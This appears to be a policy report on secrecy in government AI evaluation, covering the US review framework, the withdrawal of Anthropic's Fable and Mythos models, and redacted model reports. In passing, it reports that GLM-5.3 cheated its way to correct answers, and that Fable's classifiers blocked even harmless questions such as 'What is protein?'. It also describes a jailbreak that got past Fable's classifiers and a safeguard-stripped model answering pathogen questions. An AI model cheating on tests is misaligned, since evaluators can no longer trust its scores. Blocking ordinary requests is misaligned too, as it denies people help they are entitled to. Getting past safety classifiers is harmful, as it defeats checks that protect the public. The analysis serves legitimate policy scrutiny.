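None of the report's five main findings concerns biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Such rules limit who uses a model without restricting its publication. A government might reasonably adopt them because it worries about depending on a foreign supplier, without showing that the models make it easier to develop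 weapons.

### Running the test again

If an intelligence agency announces that a released open-weight model can guide a novice through a dangerous step in making a pathogen, but keeps its transcripts secret, a qualified laboratory can download the same weights and test the model with its own questions. If the model gives correct and detailed help, the laboratory has confirmed the claim without seeing the agency's evidence. If several laboratories try hard and get nothing useful, the agency needs to explain why its results differ. It might still be right, because its testers may have found better prompts or trained the model further.

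Several groups have tested GLM-5.3 in this way. After CAISI and Anthropic published their results in September, Japan's AI Safety Institute released an evaluation on 30 October that found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular also saw the model carry out multi-stage attacks, but found that it had cheated to get some correct answers, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that cheats can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure, and a second tester may notice what the first missed.

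Outsiders cannot do this with an unreleased model. They also could not do it in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models on undisclosed evidence and Anthropic withdrew them. Outsiders can send questions to a hosted model that is still on sale, but the developer can change the model without notice, block the questions or close the account. CAISI tested several American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't arrange. Even governments may be able to do less testing before the weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due, and they ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of how its developer was hosting it.

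A fair attempt to repeat a government's test needs the same version of the model and similar settings. For GLM-5.2, CAISI ran a compressed version that Z.ai itself seemed to offer its customers, and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Even so, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser-attack test in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month. A slightly lower score from a critic is therefore weak evidence against a government's result.

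Tests of AI models are harder to repeat when the subject is more dangerous. Testing a model's nuclear knowledge requires someone who knows the right answers, many of which are Restricted Data. Biologists may need secure facilities and legal advice, and they need to know which model to test. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy sensibly left out the answer but also did not name the model, so a virologist who doubts that the answer would have worked cannot repeat the test from that account. CivAI could privately give a qualified laboratory the model's name and the exact prompt.

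A repeat test usually comes too late to affect the decision to publish the weights, but it can inform later decisions about who should use the model. It also lets outsiders check whether an agency's past warnings were accurate, which is useful when the same agency asks them to trust its findings about an unreleased model.

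## What is known of the secret US framework for reviewing models?

Since August 2026 the US government has had a procedure for testing the most capable AI models before their release. It keeps the tests and most of the procedure secret. The executive order behind the reviews is public, and reporters have learned some of the rest from people who attended private briefings.

### Section 3 of the order

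President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the reviews, and required them to consult White House officials and the institute that houses CAISI.

Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The order doesn't require the director to give reasons and provides no appeal. It allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Section 3 does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so a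 model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before release to the partners, not before public release as press accounts usually say. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, or specify what should happen if the government finds a model too dangerous to release.

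The last clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause applies only to Section 3 and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict two Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought the voluntary review had become compulsory could not sue under this clause.

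### The finished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

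Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account of the framework, based on people briefed on those meetings. The framework reportedly defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the government's 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the developer's employees have limited access, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside the framework.

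This definition differs from the order's in two ways. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and its benchmark covers only hacking, whereas "national security risks" could include biological weapons. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether officials meant to widen the review or the people briefed were paraphrasing loosely.

The White House has barely explained why it won't publish the framework. An official told Axios on 3 August that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Officials also told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), which suggests that they don't consider it dangerous to reveal the framework's outline.

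A Semafor columnist suggested that the government had not yet developed much of a method to keep secret. This may well be right, since the framework is only seven pages long. An unfinished method would be embarrassing, but it would not justify secrecy, and the government could perhaps publish a draft and ask for comments. Secrecy may also weaken the scheme, because companies have little reason to volunteer for a framework they have not seen.

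### Leaving out open-weight models

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models from the review and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials do not appear to have publicly explained either decision. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that Nvidia staff attended the August meetings, where open models came up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met President Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. None of this shows that Nvidia obtained the exclusion.

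A pre-release review makes little sense for models that are already public, since nobody can recall their weights. There are also practical arguments for leaving out open models still in development. A large company can keep a model in a high-security environment and log every use, but a university or small start-up may not be able to. The strongest open models are Chinese, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, so the work would fall mainly on American developers with weaker models. UK AISI also estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking skill by several months. By the time an open model caught up, the government would usually have tested a closed model of similar ability, and defenders would have had some time to prepare.

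However, a review before release is most valuable when the release is irreversible. Tests of closed models can't fully replace tests of open ones, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. A few months is not long for a hospital or water company that is slow to install fixes. The exclusion might also give developers a small incentive to publish weights to avoid a month of review.

UK AISI and CAISI showed with Kimi K3 that testing an open model early is feasible. A developer who volunteered for review could give them much better access than they had to Kimi K3.

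The exclusion looks like a mistake on safety grounds. Voluntary testing should be little burden to open developers, since they could refuse it. Their best reason for staying out is the fear that a voluntary review will become compulsory, and they could judge that risk more easily if they could read the framework. The reported definition also leaves a gap. If a company plans to host a model first and publish its weights a few months after the review, the model might still count as closed during the review.

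### The lawsuit

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, and the government's legal authority. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government had set up under the same order to find and fix software flaws.

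The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy appealed two days later and sued all four agencies on 1 September, before any of them had produced a record. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked a federal court in Washington to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and either produce the records or justify withholding them by 30 September. The lawyers argued that records released much later would be of little use, because new models were already going through the review and the law that protected companies sharing information through GOLD EAGLE was due to expire at the end of September.

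The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

On 30 October the cyber director's office replied for all four agencies that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the letter and its index, which lists the withheld records and the government's reasons.

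| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index describes no record as containing the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The dates show that officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework meant to govern the process. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

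### Do the exemptions fit?

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified on national security grounds. In its letter, the government said that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Protect Democracy had already argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified. The order calls the benchmarking process classified but does not use that word for the framework, the 30-day access period or the choice of partners. The official who spoke to Axios in August also seemed to treat the framework as unclassified.

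The president's order did not require a classified framework, but its wording does not establish that officials were forbidden to classify one, because their power to classify comes from other rules. Those rules have long let officials classify a document, under certain conditions, even after someone has requested it.

The government has more trouble explaining why it showed the framework to so many companies. Perhaps everyone at the August meetings had a security clearance, officials classified the document afterwards, or only some passages are classified. If only some are, the government should release the rest unless another exemption covers them, because the Act requires agencies to disclose any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. According to the letter, no part could be separated. That is hard to believe of all seven pages, since at least one passage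 reportedly just states that the framework does not restrict released open models.

Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. A procedure that the government wrote itself does not obviously fit that description.

The government applied Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information, to the messages about trusted partners. It explained that the partners came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. This is a plausible reason to withhold names, since a company may not want competitors to know who its customers are.

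Exemption 5 protects certain internal communications, including discussions before a decision and advice from lawyers. The draft executive order seems to qualify because it reportedly includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The case for withholding the framework is weaker, because officials had finished it and shown it to outsiders, and courts have generally not let agencies use this exemption to hide rules they have already adopted. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not such a rule. A judge might accept that argument, which does not depend on whether publication would be dangerous.

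### Which secrets would help an attacker?

A record can be legally exempt from disclosure without being hazardous. The benchmark's contents are the clearest case of a real hazard because they may include working attacks on real software. Even harmless questions have to be kept out of training data. Neither reason would justify hiding the number of questions or the broad skills they test.

The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. Keeping the number from journalists and academics does little to address the usual worry, that a developer will train a model to score just below it, because the order lets the government share its assessments with developers. There may be some reason for secrecy, since a foreign government might learn something from the threshold about which hacking skills worry the NSA. Officials could still publish a rough description of what a covered frontier model can do,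 such as break into a well-defended company network without human help.

Parts of the procedure may also be sensitive, because someone trying to steal an unreleased model could use details of where the government keeps it, who can log in and what activity goes unlogged. Officials could black out those details and still publish the timetable, the offices involved, the conditions for ending a review, and what happens if a developer disagrees with the result. Reporters have already published some of this information, with no obvious harm.

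Disclosing the names of trusted partners is more dangerous than disclosing the criteria for choosing them. An organisation with early access to a powerful hacking model is an attractive target, which is a good reason to hide its name until the model is widely available. Publishing the criteria would create no similar target and would make favouritism easier to detect. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, described a hypothetical in which officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but deny it to the Democrats. Nobody outside the process could currently rule this out.

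Disclosing the legal authority for the framework seems to pose no hazard. The only record the government identified on the subject was the draft order, which it withheld as privileged. The signed order cites only the president's powers under the Constitution and "the laws of the United States". The government could name the specific laws in a paragraph without releasing its lawyers' advice.

### The coalition letter and the government's best reply

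In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute signed it, as did the consumer groups Free Press and Public Citizen. They wrote that the government has a "fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process", which it could do without releasing any test questions.

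In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret*, the group's president, Brad Carson, had earlier compared the framework to bank regulation and argued that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison is good because bank regulators publish their rules but keep their examiners' ratings of individual banks confidential.

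The coalition also warned that secrecy could entrench the most powerful companies. Stan (2026) made the same complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and pointed out that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the rules can plan a launch around them and arrange its security in advance. This advantage may be small for now, because the framework apparently does not apply to open models or to most weaker ones. It would grow if a smaller company caught up, or if the government extended the review to open models.

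Officials have not set out a full defence of the secrecy, but they could make a reasonable one. The framework is voluntary, so it is more like an agreement than a law, and the participating companies know its terms. Developers may share more about unreleased models if they expect the arrangement to stay private. The government is also still learning how to run these reviews, and publishing an early version of the framework could make it harder to change. Officials might add that foreign intelligence agencies would study any published procedure for weaknesses.

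These are decent reasons to redact some details and to wait a few weeks before publishing the rest, but much weaker reasons to withhold the whole framework three months after it was completed. Public agencies often revise published guidance, and a company can share its secrets confidentially under a procedure that everyone can read.

The defence also depends on the review being voluntary in practice. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress. The wider launch came in July, after the administration had reportedly approved it. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model. OpenAI may have agreed willingly,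 but a company that has just seen a competitor lose access to its own market has good reason to treat a government request as an order.

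## What happened when two models were withdrawn on undisclosed evidence?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched both off three days later, after the US Commerce Department barred it from giving foreigners access to them without a licence. The department gave no public reasons. But Anthropic and an outside expert soon described much of what they took to be the evidence, so the public can partly judge whether that evidence justified the order.

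### Eighteen days in June

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable to the public and offered Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor conversations with Fable and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately made them oversensitive. A reporter's question to Fable, "What is protein?", triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

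On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way to get Fable to do some security work its safeguards were supposed to block. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that night and the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but providing no details.

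Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter that afternoon, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

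On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos again but kept the controls on Fable. Mythos had fewer safeguards, but the government had approved each organisation on the list, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong people, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He did not describe them, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

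### The export-control power

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules and a list of restricted items. It can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and requires the company to get a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Secrecy makes some sense in those cases because a public notice could warn the customer, but less when the order cuts off a product with hundreds of millions of users, because they will notice that they have lost access.

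Most federal agencies have to consult the public before they make a rule, and a court can overturn their decisions as arbitrary. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from nearly all of these requirements. Lutnick therefore did not have to publish his reasons or prepare to defend the evidence in an ordinary court review. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on that ground on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

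Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern some factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

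It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software did not. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the department's likely theory "a considerable stretch". The department could have publicly answered these objections without revealing anything about the bypass.

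### Two accounts of the same week

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He posted it on X on 13 June, describing it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) recounts the post. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks thought a jailbreak that made a cyberweapon usable was serious almost by definition.

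Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gave a very different account. The company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said that before the launch, its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills.

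In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, wrote that the two accounts could not both be true and that nothing public showed which one was. But much of each could be true if officials demanded a fix while describing the problem only by phone, and Anthropic declined because what it heard sounded trivial.

The main disagreement was about how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user could get past them without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic said this was the case with Amazon's finding. Sacks described the same safeguards as the barrier between the public and Mythos's full hacking abilities, so any hole in them looked alarming. To settle the disagreement, someone had to examine what Fable had produced.

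Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner had told a Senate hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official later said this happened during authorised testing, KIRO 7 reported. If either matter influenced the decision, outsiders who rebutted the Amazon report answered only part of the government's case.

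### What outsiders learned

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first programme for rewarding people who report software flaws. She was apparently the only outside expert to have read it. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had tested the models on code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws planted in it. A model could not have remembered the planted flaws from its training, so they make this a fair test of skill, but finding them does not endanger any real system. Moussouris concluded that Fable had done ordinary defensive work and that the finding "should never have triggered an export control".

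She was well qualified and sat on one of the Commerce Department's own technical advisory committees. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic passage that Willison (2026) quotes. But Anthropic had chosen her, and might not have publicised a reviewer who agreed with the government. Her claim that the finding was not a jailbreak is also too strong, because Anthropic had built safeguards to block this work and the researchers got past them, even if the result was harmless.

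Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that the administration responded by calling her a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on what the Amazon report contained. Officials could have shown the report to an expert they chose and published the expert's opinion.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. More than 40 security leaders had signed it by 14 June, and nearly 150 eventually did. They argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", and that models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot could do the same work. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable could write a *proof of concept*, code showing that a flaw can be exploited, but only the Mythos models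 could turn one into a complete automated attack.

Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, which makes the number of signatures less impressive. They knew a great deal about what rival models could do, but could not check what Fable had done. Stamos had at least spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute. Many signatories presumably also wanted the tools back for their own work. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, accused many of them of arguing the opposite for money nine weeks earlier. If true, that would be a reason to trust them less, but their claim about rival models could still be correct.

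Anthropic published the best technical evidence on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had given the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's statement of 12 June did not mention. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

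This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little uplift. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because a task that even Haiku can do is too easy to reveal whether the same technique would unlock the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. Someone would have to try the technique on harder tasks. Anthropic may have done so, but it did not publish any such results or how many attempts each model needed. Outsiders could not run these tests themselves while the models were switched off. Even UK AISI lost access partway through evaluating them, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*.

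Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's approval of the old safeguards would be striking, because it belongs to the department that had restricted the model. But the quoted words are Anthropic's, and CAISI does not appear to have published its assessment. Krikorian wrote that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing while officials carried out the order.

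### Who stood to gain

Anthropic had the most obvious interest in calling the finding minor. It was losing sales, and it had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier at a valuation of more than $900 billion. By the end of June, both Anthropic and the Commerce Department had reason to describe the safeguards as strong, because that justified restoring the models.

Amazon's interests are less clear. It had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so it had little financial reason to invent a problem. This suggests the concern was sincere, but not that it was serious enough to justify a shutdown. Amazon declined to discuss what it told the government. The public doesn't know which other companies called, or whether any competed with Anthropic.

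Officials had an interest in defending a decision they had made within a day, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. In August a judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). She called the government's record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export controls. The ruling concerned a different department and does not prove him wrong, but it makes it harder to give the administration the benefit of the doubt.

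### The government's unpublished case

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked for the factual basis of the order, the technical evaluations behind it, and any comparison with other models, including open-weight ones (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also offered to hear classified material in private and requested an answer by 26 June, but there seems to be no public reply.

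Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, gave the most detailed official account when he testified before a House committee in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said no such review was required. As of that hearing, the government had not published an evaluation.

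If CAISI assessed the risk before the order, its reported praise for the safeguards needs explaining. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong, but not strong enough for such a capable model, or it may have tested them only after the shutdown. A dated one-page summary would probably resolve this.

The table lists the main disputed facts and who could safely have learned them.

| Disputed fact | Safe to publish | Safe only for selected people |
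|---|---|---|
| How much the jailbreak helped an attacker | The type of task and a severity rating | The full report, for Anthropic, CAISI and a few outside experts |
| Whether other models could do the same | The models' names and success rates | The exact prompts, for their developers and qualified testers |
| How strong the safeguards were overall | Hours of testing and the share of attacks that worked | The successful attacks, for Anthropic and government testers |
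| Whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem | What officials asked for, when, and the replies | Technical passages in the messages |
| What evidence Anthropic received before the order | A dated list of what officials showed or told it | The evidence itself, for Anthropic |
| Whether a China-linked group had used Mythos | Perhaps whether officials relied on this suspicion | The intelligence, for members of Congress and Anthropic staff with clearance |
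| Who assessed the risk, and when | The office and the date | Perhaps the names of individual staff |

Much of this would not help anyone break into a computer. A timeline of calls and messages could have largely settled the disagreement between Sacks and Anthropic over who had refused what. Officials had even less reason to keep the Amazon report from Anthropic, which already had the model and was the only party that could fix it.

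The jailbreak was an information hazard, but perhaps only briefly. Nobody outside Anthropic could use it on Fable from 12 June until 1 July, because Fable was switched off. Publishing it then might still have helped attackers once the model returned, or shown them how to manipulate other models. By July Anthropic had blocked the technique, and the government could probably have published most of the report. Either the report contained little that other models could not already supply, as Anthropic said, or the danger came from one particular model, as officials said, and the new classifier had dealt with it.

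Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could make the next dispute easier to settle. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much uplift it gives, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it requires, and how easily others could find it. Officials could publish the scores without revealing how the jailbreak works. But the companies would be helping to write the standard governments judge them by, so someone else should probably check the scoring.

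On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is more convincing than the government's, though officials may not have been wrong to act. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily get past the safeguards, Fable could pose the kind of national security risk that would prompt intervention with other technologies. Officials with a worrying report and a model already on sale might reasonably have asked for a pause of a few days while CAISI investigated. Shutting the models down worldwide without giving the company a written finding is much harder to defend.

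### Why biology and open weights are different

Critics of secret evidence can fairly cite this case, but it is only one and may not be typical. A company that thinks the evidence against it is weak has good reason to publicise the dispute, while one that finds the evidence convincing may quietly withdraw its model. The public would then hear mostly about cases where the evidence was weak.

The evidence was also unusually easy to check because it concerned hacking. Anthropic could run the same tasks on eight other models within days and see whether the code worked. If Amazon had reported that Fable could guide a novice through making a pathogen, nobody could have settled the matter so quickly, and Anthropic would have taken a greater risk by showing the report to an outside expert.

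Fable was also a hosted model, so the mistake, if it was one, deprived users of access for less than three weeks. A letter sent three days after release would have come too late to withdraw an open-weight model.

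## What can a redacted report show?

The government restricted Fable without publishing any findings. Developers usually publish a report when they release a model, but they often leave out parts they consider dangerous or commercially sensitive. A *redacted report* is a published document with passages removed. A reader can still learn a lot from one, depending on which passages are missing.

### What a reader needs

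If a developer reports only that its model scored 60% on a private virology test, readers learn very little. If each question has two possible answers, random guessing would score about 50% on average. If practising virologists average 40%, the model may be giving expert advice, but not if they average 95%. The developer may have tested a version that refused a third of the questions, in which case someone who removed the refusals could get a much higher score. Readers also need to know what score would have worried the developer, and whether the developer chose that score before seeing the results. The developer can disclose all of this without publishing the questions.

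Two documents from 2025 recommend what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, published in March, reflects discussions among the large AI developers that belong to the forum. It sorts information from biology tests into three tiers: public, shared among trusted networks (such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers), and private. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August, is a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, and draws on consultations with 23 experts inside and outside the companies. It grades how well a developer describes its tests rather than the quality of the tests, so a bad test can meet every criterion if the developer documents it properly.

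| What the reader needs | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Full version for trusted networks only | Type of attacker, route to misuse, and the model's role |
| Sample question | One, without the hazardous details | One, with an answer and a note on whether it is typical |
| Size and scoring of the test | General method, with full details for public tests | Number of questions, format, and who wrote and checked the answers |
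| How testers drew out the model's abilities | Trusted networks, though the hours spent could be public | Prompts, tools, limits, and which safeguards were on |
| Results | Main findings and human scores | Average or best score, error margins, number of runs, human scores |
| Interpretation | Overall risk level, with detailed analysis for trusted networks | Conclusion, what would have changed it, and notable disagreements |
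| Ways to exploit a particular model | Private until fixed, or for a set time such as 12 months | Developer may omit them if a third party sees them |

According to both documents, a developer can safely publish a sample question with the dangerous words blacked out. STREAM includes an invented example about modifying a pathogen. It leaves out the pathogen, the gene and the method but keeps the wording of the task. A note in the answer says that four steps, about 600 words, were removed, and another places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A virologist could tell from this roughly what skill the test measures, but an attacker would learn very little.

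The Frontier Model Forum and STREAM disagree most about whether to publish the interpretation of results. The Forum would share a detailed analysis only with trusted networks. STREAM asks developers to explain publicly how they got from the scores to their conclusion and what results would have changed it. STREAM seems right about this, because naming the step where a model helps most may be hazardous, but saying that a score above 70% would have led to more safeguards is not.

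The Frontier Model Forum also allows disclosure to vary with the result. Some experts argue that a developer should reveal more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide if the claim is true. A developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold might publish little beyond the overall risk level. This is sensible for safety, but people who want to restrict a model will often have the least detailed reports. Readers could also infer the result if a developer that normally publishes ten pages publishes only one.

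### What three developers left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model reports from the spring of 2025 with STREAM, a reporting checklist they had helped to write. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed then available. All three came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows what developers chose to include without the checklist.

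For its best-documented test, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of the 23 criteria that applied. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19, and OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Between them, the companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each could have improved its report by copying the others. No company gave a sample question, a full account of how it drew out the model's abilities, or the conditions under which it would have reached a different conclusion. The risk of revealing hazardous information might explain the first two omissions, but it hardly explains the third.

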